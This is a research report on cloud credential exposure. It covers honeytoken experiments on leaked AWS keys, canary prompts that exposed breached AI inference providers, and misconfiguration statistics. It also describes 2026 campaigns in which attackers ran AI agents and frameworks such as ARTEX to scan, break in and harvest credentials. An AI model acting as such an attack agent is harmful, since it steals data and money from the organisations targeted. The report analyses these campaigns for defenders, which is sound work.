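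Permiso, a cloud security firm, put a working AWS key on GitHub on 25 June 2024 and turned on full logging of Amazon Bedrock, the service that gives AWS customers access to AI models. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that within minutes somebody was using the key for a sexual role-playing chat service. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* gives a slower timeline. Strangers tried the key on Bedrock within minutes, and attempts continued from 12 different networks, but heavy use began only on 5 August, almost six weeks later. The chat service then made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days, which accounted for most of the $3,500 bill. AWS had restricted the key on 1 August, but the restrictions did not yet cover Bedrock. AWS blocked the model use about 35 hours after the surge began.

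The six weeks matter for interpreting every other experiment. A first attempt within minutes shows that an owner has little time to revoke a key before strangers have a copy, but serious losses may come much later or never. Comparitech and Unit 42 saw attackers exploit a key almost as soon as they had it. Permiso's visitors mostly waited, and the log doesn't record why. They may have sold the key, or saved it for later while other stolen keys still worked.

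In early 2025, Entro, another firm that sells protection for software credentials, reported a similar test with keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. The first attempt came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest, according to Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild*. Those who tried the keys first checked which AI models the account could use, then made hundreds of attempts to run them, all of which failed because Entro had withheld permission. The average is hard to reconcile with Clutch's result for Reddit, where a key went untried for at least a day. One delay that long would raise the average above 17 minutes unless Entro had planted more than 80 keys. Cabra doesn't say how many there were, and the article's chart of times by place comes from Cybenari, not Entro's test. Someone may have tried Entro's Reddit keys far sooner than Clutch's, or the average may cover only the keys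 that someone tried quickly.

Two experiments in 2026 instead measured the time from theft to first use. Both used honeypots, decoy servers that invite attack, and put fake AWS credentials in files that visitors could read. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) covers five days in May, with a decoy that looked like a system for running AI software. In six cases someone tried to log in to AWS with the stolen key 30 to 105 seconds after the theft, and in a seventh after 37 minutes. In the fastest case the machine that used the key had never visited the decoy, so somebody had passed the key on within half a minute. Others kept trying one of the keys for at least 17 hours after the researcher shut the decoy down.

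The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) reported an even shorter delay in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*. Six machines visited the blogger's decoys between late August and early September, and on two days a visitor tried stolen keys on Bedrock ten seconds after taking them. All the attempts failed because the keys had no permissions. The visitors asked for Amazon's cheapest model, which could mean they were checking the keys before selling them.

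Ten seconds is too fast for a person, but it doesn't point to an AI agent. hrbrmstr attributes the visits to a single script, and the repeated pattern fits that explanation. These times also leave out how long the decoy had been online before the thief arrived, which can be most of the delay before an ordinary server's credentials are tried. Comparing ten seconds here with 127 seconds on GitHub therefore doesn't show that servers are more dangerous.

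All the planted keys were for AWS, even in the tests about AI. None of these experiments measured how soon someone tries a leaked OpenAI or Anthropic key, although GitGuardian's counts show leaks of AI keys growing faster than other leaks. The experiments also left out passwords and database logins, which thieves may take longer to try because a password doesn't always come with the address of the system it opens.

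### Credentials planted in AI prompts

The largest experiment so far tested inference providers, the companies that run language models. Earlier researchers had not considered them as a place where keys could leak. When a programmer's AI tool passes a real key to a model, the provider can see the key, and so can anyone who has broken into the provider's systems. To test whether anyone was looking, Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, planted credentials in two million prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published in November by Dragos's chief research officer, HD Moore, reports that the team found three breached providers.

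KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes a team that sent prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained its own fake secrets, including AWS keys to empty accounts. Because each key exists in only one prompt, it identifies which request somebody read, along with the model and provider. The evidence of theft is unusually strong because an attacker could not have found the same key on GitHub or guessed it.

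In the largest incident, thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys from one provider during a few short periods in late October. That was about one prompt in 10,000 across the whole experiment, but every request Dragos had sent to that provider in those periods. A customer's risk depended on which provider handled a request and when. The earliest theft dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew of a breach until Dragos told them. Some stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. This is plausible, but the providers have not confirmed it.

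In some cases the attacker tested a key within hours, then searched for stored data and tried to switch on AI models. That is slower than is typical for keys leaked on GitHub, but nobody had published these keys. A thief could have obtained them only through a company that the customer had paid to process the prompt. Some of the stolen requests had asked for Zero Data Retention, under which a provider promises not to store prompts after answering them.

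People other than thieves also used the planted secrets. On an open marketplace for AI services, some sellers offered low prices and recorded customers' requests. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. The systems of a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, also opened the planted links in more than half the prompts sent to its models, although opening a link is weaker evidence of misuse than trying a password.

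OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many inference providers, responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the Zero Data Retention label from 125 of the model services it lists, some of them only as a precaution. It said the tests had found no breach of its own systems. By 1 December it had not named the providers it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos has not named the three providers it found breached either, so customers can't tell whether these are the same companies or whether their own prompts passed through a breached provider.

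Dragos also recorded one attacker, who appeared to have broken into two of the providers, using ARTEX from 1 November. The attacker used it only to check that keys they already had still worked, which a scanner can do. KBY Technologies adds that only a small fraction of the traffic carried an ARTEX identifier, so the attacker may have used it for more than the logs show.

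## How common are cloud misconfigurations, and how often do they lead to intrusions?

An attacker without a leaked credential can still get into a cloud account through a misconfiguration. Most misconfigurations fall into five categories. Anyone who finds the address of public storage, or of a service without a login such as an open database, can access it. A weak login has a guessable password or lacks multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. Excessive permissions and old keys that nobody has removed don't let outsiders in by themselves, but they make a break-in or a leak worse.

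### How common each kind is

The newest figures come from companies that sell security or monitoring software and examine their own customers. Andrew (2026), in *2026 Cloud Security Index*, used 12 months of data, up to July 2026, from 3,000 organisations. Andrew is head of security at Intruder, the firm that also searched web applications for keys. The study gives the share of accounts on each of the three big clouds that had a given problem, and lists the ten most common problems for each. These are the closest matches to the five kinds:

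| Kind | What Andrew counted | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public storage | No account-wide block on public files | 81% | 36% | not listed |
| Open services | At least one exposed service | 76% | 64% | 8% |
| Weak logins | Users without MFA (Azure), or no MFA for logging in to machines (Google Cloud) | not listed | 55% | 77% |
| Excessive permissions | A policy that lets users raise their own permissions (AWS), or a software account with too many (Google Cloud) | 83% | not listed | 53% |
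| Old keys | Keys not rotated, or rotation not set up | 71% | 67% | 31% |

Many of these figures measure missing safeguards. The 81% for AWS storage is the share of accounts that had not switched on a setting that overrides mistakes on individual folders, and every folder in those accounts may still be private. Similarly, the 36% for Azure refers to a setting that allows public files but doesn't make any file public. Andrew also reports that 84% of AWS accounts had permissive network rules for sensitive connections. Amazon's default rules let all traffic through and rely on a second firewall around each machine to block it, so many of these owners have probably kept the default. Andrew accepts that such rules may expose nothing dangerous today.

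The exposed services probably include some that are reachable from the internet but require a password. If so, 76% is an upper limit on the share of AWS accounts with a service that anyone can use without a password.

CyCognito, another security firm, ranked two of the clouds in the opposite order. According to BetaNews' *Critical vulnerabilities found across all cloud providers*, CyCognito found at least one security issue or misconfiguration on 38% of the assets, such as websites and servers, hosted on Google Cloud and on 15% of those hosted on AWS. CyCognito counted individual assets, while Andrew counted whole accounts. An AWS customer with hundreds of secure servers and one misconfigured one would barely raise CyCognito's percentage but would count fully toward Andrew's, so neither ranking is much help in choosing a cloud.

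The best trend data is on old keys. Datadog's yearly *State of Cloud Security* (2026) covers thousands of the monitoring company's customers, examined mostly in September 2026. Among AWS user accounts with an active access key, the share with a key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Among Google Cloud's service accounts, which software uses, the share rose from about 17% to 29%. In Microsoft's cloud, it fell from about 17% in 2024 to 13% in 2026. Andrew's 71% for AWS is higher because one neglected key is enough to count a whole account, and probably also because Intruder treats a key as overdue well before it is three years old.

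AI services are adding to the supply of long-lived keys. Datadog found that nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini models in the cloud use long-lived Gemini keys. On Azure, 97% of organisations with the AI service have not disabled the permanent keys that Microsoft creates by default. The $3,500 bill in Permiso's experiment shows why thieves want such access.

Companies are slowly improving how their staff log in to the cloud. In 2024, 45% of Datadog's AWS customers had staff who signed in to AWS through separate permanent accounts instead of the company's central login, and by 2026 that had fallen to 37%. Attackers still exploit weak logins. In early 2026, one group using AI tools got into hundreds of FortiGate firewalls through exposed login pages with weak passwords and no MFA.

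Permissions are the one area in Andrew's data where larger organisations do worse. Weak controls on identities and permissions affected 87% of organisations with up to 250 employees and 98% of those with more than 10,000. Part of the difference arises because larger organisations have more permissions, and one bad one is enough to count. But larger organisations also have more services that could be exposed, and exposed services become rarer as organisations grow, so large organisations seem to find permissions harder to control than other settings. The problem extends to suppliers. Tenable (2026), also a security vendor, reported that at 53% of organisations an outside account could take on critical excessive permissions.

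The customers in these studies pay somebody to look for problems, so they probably run tidier systems than average. Fix times also suggest this. Andrew's typical times ranged from 7 to 35 days and were longest at companies with 1,000 to 5,000 employees, which may have large clouds and small security teams. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the US telecoms company Verizon, also covered the cloud accounts of organisations' suppliers and other partners. Half of the weak passwords and bad permission settings in those accounts were still unfixed after almost eight months, and only 23% of these third parties had fully fixed their missing or badly set up MFA.

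### How many intrusions begin with a misconfiguration

None of these studies tracked which of the misconfigured accounts attackers entered. Figures on how intrusions begin come from organisations that investigate incidents or collect data on them. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) gives separate figures for incidents on Google's own cloud and for cases that Mandiant investigated on all major clouds and online software services. Mandiant is a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients, and its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers its work for the whole of 2025. Verizon analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, gathered from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurance brokers.

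| Cases | Software flaws | Weak or stolen credentials | Misconfiguration | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents on Google Cloud, second half of 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% | 21% | Google Cloud |
| Cases on major clouds and online software, second half of 2025 | 2% | 21% | 7% | Mandiant, for Google Cloud |
| Cloud cases, 2025 | 6% | 16% | not listed | Mandiant |
| All investigations, 2025 | 32% | 9% | not listed | Mandiant |
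| Breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% | 13% | counted separately | Verizon |

On these figures, attackers got in through a misconfiguration in between 7% and 21% of cloud intrusions in late 2025. The range is wide largely because the victims differ. Google's own incidents involve software that customers install and run on rented machines, and the attackers ranged from cryptocurrency miners to state-backed spies. A firm that loses some computing time to a miner rarely hires Mandiant. Mandiant's clients are more likely to have lost data, since attackers went after data in 73% of its cloud cases in that half-year, often from services such as Salesforce and Microsoft 365. The vendor maintains the software for these services and the customer controls little more than the logins, so attackers have few flaws to exploit. Instead, they phone the help desk and persuade staff to reset a password.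 Such calls were the most common way in among Mandiant's cloud cases in 2025, at 23%.

Google and Mandiant also categorize incidents differently. Google groups services that have no login with those that have weak credentials, so part of its 27.2% is misconfiguration. Adding the 21% for misconfiguration and 4.9% for exposed interfaces, 53% of Google's incidents began with a weakness the owner could have fixed by changing a setting or a password. Mandiant counts credentials as stolen even if attackers took them from databases or code repositories left open by accident, so an intrusion that began with an open database may appear in its figures as a stolen password.

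Verizon's count of how attackers get in leaves out misconfigurations that leak data directly. If a company exposes its customers' records by mistake, Verizon classes the breach as an error, in the same group as letters sent to the wrong person. Errors made up 8% of breaches in the 2026 edition of Verizon's breach report, and misconfigurations caused some part of that 8%. Becker's Hospital Review, summarizing Verizon's healthcare data, lists misconfiguration as the third most common type of error, after misdelivery and loss.

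All five rows record only the first step of an intrusion, which makes a large difference for credentials. Verizon found that credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches. The same study found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, according to *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* by the non-profit Center for Internet Security. The 13% is lower than in earlier editions, but the figures are not quite comparable. Part of the fall came from Verizon's decision to count pretexting, which means tricking people with an invented story, as a separate category (Security Point Break, 2026).

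This way of counting understates the role of excessive permissions most. An attacker has to be inside an account before its permissions matter, so excessive permissions are rarely the first step and appear in no row of the table, however much damage they do.

### Are misconfigurations becoming less important?

In the first half of 2025, 47.1% of incidents on Google Cloud began with weak or absent credentials and 29.4% with misconfigurations, according to Google Cloud's Threat Horizons report for that period. Six months later, both shares had fallen and software flaws had overtaken them. Google thinks its secure default settings and credential protections may have pushed attackers towards flaws in customers' software. A Google Cloud employee was more cautious in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026). The employee expected some readers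 to credit AI with finding more software flaws, but suggested that "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct".

The samples also seem small. Google's four published shares for the first half of 2025 are 47.1%, 29.4%, 11.8% and 2.9%, which match 16, 10, 4 and 1 incidents out of 34, and the shares for the second half fit a total of 81. If these are the real totals, the number of incidents that began with a misconfiguration rose from 10 to 17, and their share fell because incidents that began with software flaws increased much faster. Google describes its data as a subset of what it observed, so the higher count doesn't prove that misconfigurations did more harm, but the lower share is only weak evidence that they did less.

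The rise in incidents caused by software flaws looks real, although Google may overstate it, because it gives the same earlier figure, 2.9%, for all software flaws and for one type of flaw. Based on the figures for the other three categories, software flaws caused at most 4 of the 34 earlier incidents, compared with 36 of the 81 later ones. Some of the later incidents came from a single serious flaw in a widely used web framework. It became public in December 2025, and attackers were using it to install mining software within about 48 hours.

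All of these figures describe 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that Verizon's data ends before the surge in AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Datadog found that the median cloud service had 4 serious flaws in February 2026 and 16 in November, so software flaws have probably taken a larger share of intrusions since. (Datadog dates Google's 44.5% to the first half of 2026, but it belongs to the second half of 2025. Google named the edition after the period in which it came out.)

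### How soon attackers find an open service

In 2021, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team put 320 honeypots on public clouds around the world. Each offered a common service, such as remote login, file sharing or a database, and some accounts had easily guessed passwords. Attackers broke into 80% of the honeypots within 24 hours and all of them within a week. One attacker used scripts to break into 96% of the 80 decoy databases within a 30-second span.

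The CyberDesserts decoy of May 2026 suggests that open services still attract visitors quickly. It used a different service and different bait from Unit 42's honeypots, so comparing the two can't show whether attackers have become faster.

Most accounts survive with several misconfigurations each, even though guessable passwords on cloud servers fail within a week. The main reason is probably that the weaknesses in Unit 42's decoys let attackers in, while most of the problems in Andrew's table don't by themselves. Some owners have surely also had intruders without noticing. Once attackers find an opening, what they gain depends on the other weaknesses behind it.

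### Harmless alone, serious together

Suppose a company leaves a test database open to the internet. If the database contains only invented records, the company has lost nothing. But if it also contains a working key that lets its holder change permissions, an intruder could use the key to take over the whole cloud account. The open database, the exposed key and the key's permissions would each appear as a modest finding on a separate list, though together they allow a serious breach.

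Google describes Mandiant cases in which intruders got credentials from poorly secured interfaces, badly configured code repositories and systems exposed by accident. In one case, they sent fraudulent text messages through the victim's messaging service. In another, an intruder entered a company's systems in late 2025 using AWS keys that Mandiant suspects leaked in a 2022 break-in at a password manager. The keys would have been useless if the company had revoked them in the meantime.

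The best-known example is the attack on Microsoft by the Russian state-backed group Midnight Blizzard, which became public in January 2024. Andrew traces it to guessed passwords on an old test account without MFA. According to Microsoft, the intruders used that account to take over an old test application with far-reaching permissions in the company's main systems, and from there they read senior executives' email. Neither the weak login nor the broad permissions would have done much harm alone.

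Cloud misconfigurations are common. Tenable's 2025 report found that 54% of organisations stored at least one secret in the settings of Amazon's container service, where anyone with permission to read the settings can see it. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reported that only about half of AWS machines enforced the newer version of the internal service that gives each machine its credentials. With the older version, an outsider may need only a website flaw to obtain those credentials. In Datadog's 2026 data, 14% of organisations run machines in the AWS account that manages all their others. An intruder who takes over one of those machines may be able to reach the entire organisation.

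It is much harder to say how often these weaknesses connect. Since 76% of Andrew's AWS accounts had an exposed service and 83% had a policy that lets users raise their own permissions, at least 59% must have had both. The combination is dangerous only if the exposed service gives access to a user who has that policy, and none of the studies measured how often it does. A scanner that checks each setting separately can't detect this access either. Tracing the connections used to require a person, but Datadog reports that autonomous agents can now link ordinary weaknesses like these in intrusions that last several days.

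## What have attackers done with AI agents so far?

In 2026, companies and government agencies described at least six campaigns in which attackers used AI to exploit exposed systems or collect credentials. The victims had the same kinds of weaknesses that criminals had exploited for years without AI, such as a login page open to the internet or a secret in public code. The AI's share of the work varied widely. In one campaign, it mainly helped a person maintain scanning software. In another, an agent went from searching public code to taking data from an organisation's cloud vault in five minutes.

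### FortiGate firewalls, January and February

A firewall controls which traffic may enter a network, so an intruder who logs in as an administrator can change the rules to get in. On 20 February, Amazon's security researchers reported that a Russian-speaking attacker, apparently after money, had broken into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. According to The Hacker News (2026), the break-ins happened between 11 January and 18 February, and Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited flaws in the firewalls' software. The owners had left the administration pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no MFA.

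The attacker averaged about 15 devices a day, but scripts can work much faster. Another attacker's scripts broke into dozens of Unit 42's decoy databases within 30 seconds. Trying likely passwords on thousands of machines doesn't require AI, so this campaign is weak evidence that agents make attacks faster. Amazon's argument was about the attacker's skill. CJ Moses, a security chief at the company, wrote of basic gaps "that AI helped an unsophisticated actor exploit at scale".

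The attacker used commercial AI services to plan, manage and conduct the attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the AI did much more than write code. A person still decided to run the campaign and directed the services. Amazon could judge that person's skill from the evidence it collected, but nobody can observe what they would have achieved without AI. The targets were also easy, since even a poor hacker needs little help to guess a weak password.

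### The Bissa scanner, April

Attackers leave their own systems open too. The DFIR Report, a group that publishes detailed accounts of intrusions, describes one case in *Bissa Scanner Exposed*. Anyone on the internet could read the attacker's server, which held more than 13,000 files about an operation to break into websites and steal their secrets. These files let the group study the operation from the attacker's side.

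The attacker broke in through React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web framework. The flaw, which became public in December 2025, lets an outsider run programs on a server without logging in. The attacker's scanner seems to have tried millions of targets, and its logs contain confirmed compromises of more than 900 companies, so fewer than one target in a thousand yielded a confirmed break-in. On each compromised server, the scanner looked for credentials, especially in environment files, where programmers keep a program's settings and often its passwords. The attacker's online storage contained more than 30,000 differently named environment files from 10 to 21 April. The storage had more than 65,000 entries in all because the system repeatedly uploaded the same victims' files.

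The scanner carried out the break-ins, and the attacker used Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to understand the scanner's code, find out why it was missing targets, review test results and document the project. Storage records go back to September 2025, three months before React2Shell became public, so the attacker probably already had a collection system and adapted it to the new flaw. AI may well have made this quicker, but the files contain no comparison with the same work done by hand.

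One person seems to have run the whole operation. After each break-in, the scanner sent the operator a short message about the victim and the secrets it had found. These messages made each victim quick to understand, but the operator still chose whom to pursue, concentrating on victims who looked valuable, mostly in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. The attacker had bank details, tax records and Social Security numbers from one of them, a tax advisory firm. The server also held data from a payments company and a payroll platform, though the investigators couldn't establish how the attacker had got into either.

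The attackers in this campaign stole credentials but didn't use them to get in. A break-in like this leaks the secrets stored on a server, and those secrets keep working after the owner fixes the flaw, until somebody revokes them.

### A credential harvest in under six hours

The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published by Google's Threat Intelligence Group on 8 September, describes a case from the second quarter of 2026. An attacker who seemed to want money broke into one organisation's cloud systems, then combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions into a group of cooperating agents. The agents scanned for weaknesses in other organisations and collected thousands of credentials.

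Accounts of Google's findings differ on what took under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) and The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) apply the figure to the theft, while CyberInsider applies it to building and launching the operation. The accounts are consistent if the attacker planned, built and ran everything within the six hours. In that case, the agents collected at least several hundred credentials an hour, though there could be far fewer victims than credentials because one server can hold dozens of them.

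People broke into the first organisation and prepared the instructions that the agents used as playbooks for scanning and collecting. The agents then corrected errors and changed network addresses without an operator while the operation was running, whereas the Bissa attacker had used AI to repair a scanner. The agents' traffic came from the first victim's systems, so it looked legitimate to the other victims. According to CyberInsider, Google thought the operation's speed and independence were significant but its techniques were not new.

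SiliconANGLE reported that Google had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reported a narrower claim, that Google had seen nobody run a system that discovers unknown software flaws and exploits them entirely by itself. The six-hour case, in which agents worked without an operator, seems to contradict the first version. It is compatible with the second, because the agents applied known techniques after a person had set them up.

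Google separately found an attacker's server that had been left open. It ran Recon, an agent-based platform that later became a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Those secrets came from an unstated number of thefts, so the total can't be compared with the six-hour harvest.

Google also reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group used Gemini, Google's AI model, to design a system that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself. The group did not succeed in building it, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved.

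### ARTEX and the ConnectWise compromise

The six-hour attacker had to assemble a system of agents. From July 2026 attackers could instead download one, ARTEX, which a developer had published on GitHub. Users give it a goal in ordinary language, and its agents pursue it with little further human involvement, using another supplier's language model. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, various attackers had been using it since at least August.

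The largest ARTEX case in the alert, by number of organisations, involves ConnectWise, a US company whose software helps IT firms manage their customers' systems. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, attributes the case to a state-backed group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940. In a supply chain attack, the attacker compromises a supplier to reach its customers. The group abused the credentials of applications in customers' Microsoft 365 environments, which include their email and documents.

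The FBI counted more than 2,250 tenants (organisations' separate areas within a cloud service) that attackers could reach through ConnectWise's cloud backup product. The attackers may have taken data from far fewer.

Much of this scale came from the choice of supplier. Backup software needs wide access to the data it copies, so compromising the supplier can expose thousands of customers with or without an agent. Agents matter more once the attackers are inside, because each tenant has its own users, files and permissions, and a small team could not explore 2,250 tenants by hand in a reasonable time. Microsoft calls the campaign "AI-driven" in its headline, but in its summary it claims only that ARTEX accelerated the compromise.

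The FBI also reported that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (control of an account with administrator-like powers) in under three hours. This figure may come from the ConnectWise campaign, since the FBI cites the same source for it and for the ConnectWise count. It covers only the faster intrusions, so it can't be used to estimate the typical time.

In the alert's other main example, financially motivated attackers targeted South Korean financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. Other victims were in government, energy, healthcare and several other sectors. The FBI concluded that ARTEX lets people with little technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once.

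The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub in October, after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet. The FBI thinks the total is much higher, because other consoles sit on private networks. Some consoles may belong to testers working with permission, and each may have run many attacks or none, so the count is a better measure of ARTEX's popularity than of intrusions.

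The FBI footnotes these figures, so they appear to come from earlier research by others. The bureau took the findings seriously enough to repeat them, but its alert is not an independent count.

On 25 November, Microsoft named six groups that had abused ARTEX. Under its naming scheme, two are Chinese, two are North Korean, and the other two, including Storm-0940, have temporary labels. State-backed groups had skilled staff before ARTEX existed, and Microsoft described them as using it to speed up their existing work. The FBI's point was about a different sort of user, people with little expertise, and its summary doesn't identify any. The FortiGate campaign is better evidence that AI helps unskilled attackers, though it ended months before ARTEX came out.

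### From public code to a cloud vault in five minutes

In a case Microsoft published on 5 November, an agent searched public GitHub repositories and found a live application secret, which works as the password for a program's own account in Microsoft's cloud. Five minutes after it began, the agent was taking data from the victim's cloud vault, a service for storing passwords and keys. When it ran into an error, it recovered in about 28 seconds.

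The script in Unit 42's 2023 experiment also took about five minutes to use a leaked AWS key, but it could follow the same steps in every account, starting large machines to mine cryptocurrency. An application secret is harder to exploit with a fixed script because permissions vary so much between applications. Microsoft's agent had to find out what this application could reach, in an organisation its programmer had never seen, and get from there to the vault.

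The recovery from the error most clearly shows what an agent adds. A script can deal only with the errors its programmer expected, while an agent can read an unfamiliar error message and try something else. A person could do this too, but would need much of those 28 seconds just to read the message and think. However, this is a single recovery, and a well-written script can also get past a simple fault by retrying.

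The agent found the secret, checked it, worked out what it gave access to and used it, which are four of the five stages between an exposure and a profit. The attackers may have reached the fifth, since they also used the victim's AI services. A person had at least chosen the tool and set its goal. Microsoft describes the agents as "operating on behalf of threat actors", which doesn't make clear whether a person chose the victim or only told the agent what kind of secret to look for.

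The five minutes are counted from when the agent started work. The secret could have been public for a day or for years by then, so the owner may have had plenty of time to revoke it beforehand, but had almost none once the agent found it.

Thieves in the honeytoken experiments were often much slower to exploit what they found. Most of Codatus's visitors only checked that a key worked, and heavy use of Permiso's key began weeks after the first attempt. An agent can go straight from that check to the rest of the attack, so an owner who relies on noticing the check may not have the days or weeks that a slower thief would allow.

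The secret in this case was one of several. Jones reported that from 28 October, attackers used live application credentials to sign in to a number of tenants from a single internet address. In one tenant they took credentials and data from vaults and ordinary storage. Researchers also saw attempts to exploit software flaws and steal login tokens, so the attackers were not relying on leaked secrets alone.

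On 4 November, the day before Microsoft's publication, the security company Todyl described a campaign from the same address in which attackers used stolen application secrets to enter Microsoft 365 and Azure systems. Microsoft said the two sets of activity overlapped. The agreement between the two reports makes it more certain that the campaign took place, but the evidence for the five-minute timing comes from Microsoft.

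Microsoft was in a position to time the whole intrusion, from the search to the theft, because it owns GitHub and runs the login system and the vault. Few other investigators could have done so. Microsoft also chose which intrusion to describe in detail, so the five-minute figure is good evidence that an agent can work this fast against a real organisation, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

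### React2Keys, November

Eleven months after React2Shell became public, attackers were still finding unpatched servers. On 30 November, CloudSEK's *React2Keys* described a campaign that had used the flaw to steal more than 50,000 credentials between 9 and 19 November. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, had got into the attackers' systems. It recovered a 1.9-million-line record of stolen data and a toolkit of more than 900,000 files, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations*.

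CloudSEK counted more than 19,000 victims but only about 400 organisations. Faisal makes clear that the victims are servers, which would mean an average of nearly 50 compromised servers per organisation. That seems high for a campaign that also hit small businesses, so the 400 may be only the organisations that CloudSEK could identify. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls the stolen credentials logins, but they included API keys, cloud tokens and the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets.

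The available figures don't clearly show that React2Keys was larger than the Bissa operation, which exploited the same flaw and had more than 900 confirmed company compromises. CloudSEK's total of 19,000 for React2Keys looks much bigger because it counts machines rather than companies. React2Keys's ten-day timespan is more impressive, but the Bissa logs don't give an equivalent period.

Faisal says that after each theft, AI tools checked whether the credentials worked, estimated their value and sorted them by type, without a person involved. In the Bissa operation, one person had still looked through the victims and picked the promising ones. If Faisal's account is right, the React2Keys attackers had handed part of that judgement to AI, although a simple rule such as "put cloud keys first" could also do some of it.

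It is less clear how much AI contributed to the break-ins. Faisal's article concludes that AI also found and exploited the targets, but the steps it describes are automatically monitoring for newly launched websites and attacking a flaw with a known exploit, both of which scripts can do. CloudSEK calls the operation "fully automated", but so were many older campaigns that used no AI. React2Keys shows that attackers use AI to process what they steal, but it is weaker evidence that agents choose their own way into a system.

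The attackers had started to use some of the credentials. They ran AI requests on stolen Claude Code accounts, at the owners' expense, and tested whether stolen cryptocurrency credentials could move money. *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) describes the attackers as stockpiling the valuable credentials. They had also stolen temporary cloud credentials, which expire by themselves. Checking credentials automatically as soon as they are stolen would let the attackers use the temporary ones before they expire.

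### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on defending computer systems, reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC judged the attacks to be faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

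The six campaigns support most of this. React2Shell had a fix, the FortiGate owners could have closed their administration pages or required MFA, and the owner of the application secret on GitHub could have revoked it. Google's and Microsoft's cases clearly show the speed. The claim that attacks have become cheaper is plausible, but it can't be tested against the accounts of these campaigns because they don't include the attackers' spending.

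Attacks that use only familiar techniques can still have new effects. If agents can do a skilled person's work in minutes, it becomes worth attackers' time to pursue small organisations and obscure credentials that they used to ignore. The NCSC's judgement is reassuring about which defences work, but less so for owners who have put off applying them because no attacker has targeted them before.

In April, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* described attackers as pursuing the same objectives as before but faster and at larger scale, typically with a person still involved. The campaigns of autumn 2026 were also after data, money and access. However, people have become less involved in at least some intrusions since April. In the vault case, the agent worked so fast that few people could have reviewed its decisions.

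John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, went further in September. "At this point, we can assume that all threat actors are using AI", he told The Hacker News, adding "in some capacity". This is a sensible planning assumption for defenders, but it includes people who ask a chatbot to translate a fraudulent email, so we can't tell from it how many attackers use agents.

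### The campaigns compared

The times in the table measure different things. Some cover a whole campaign, while Microsoft's five minutes cover part of a single intrusion.

| Campaign | Exposure used | Time | Scale | What people still did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate, January–February | Open administration pages with weak passwords | 39 days | More than 600 devices in 55 countries | Directed the campaign, with AI helping throughout | Amazon, in The Hacker News |
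| Bissa scanner, April | React2Shell, then secrets in files | 12 days of stored files | More than 900 companies | Ran the operation and chose which victims to pursue | The DFIR Report |
| Six-hour harvest, April–June | Weaknesses found by scanning | Under 6 hours | Thousands of credentials | Made the first break-in and set up the agents | Google, in SiliconANGLE |
| ConnectWise, reported in October | A supplier's access and application credentials | Possibly under 3 hours to privileged access | Access to more than 2,250 tenants | Ran a campaign that ARTEX accelerated | Microsoft and the FBI |
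| Application secrets, from 28 October | Live secret in public code | 5 minutes to the vault | Several tenants, with data taken from at least one | Chose the tool and set the goal | Microsoft and Jones |
| React2Keys, 9–19 November | React2Shell, then secrets on servers | 10 days | More than 50,000 credentials from 19,000 servers | Built the system and gathered the valuable credentials | CloudSEK and Faisal |

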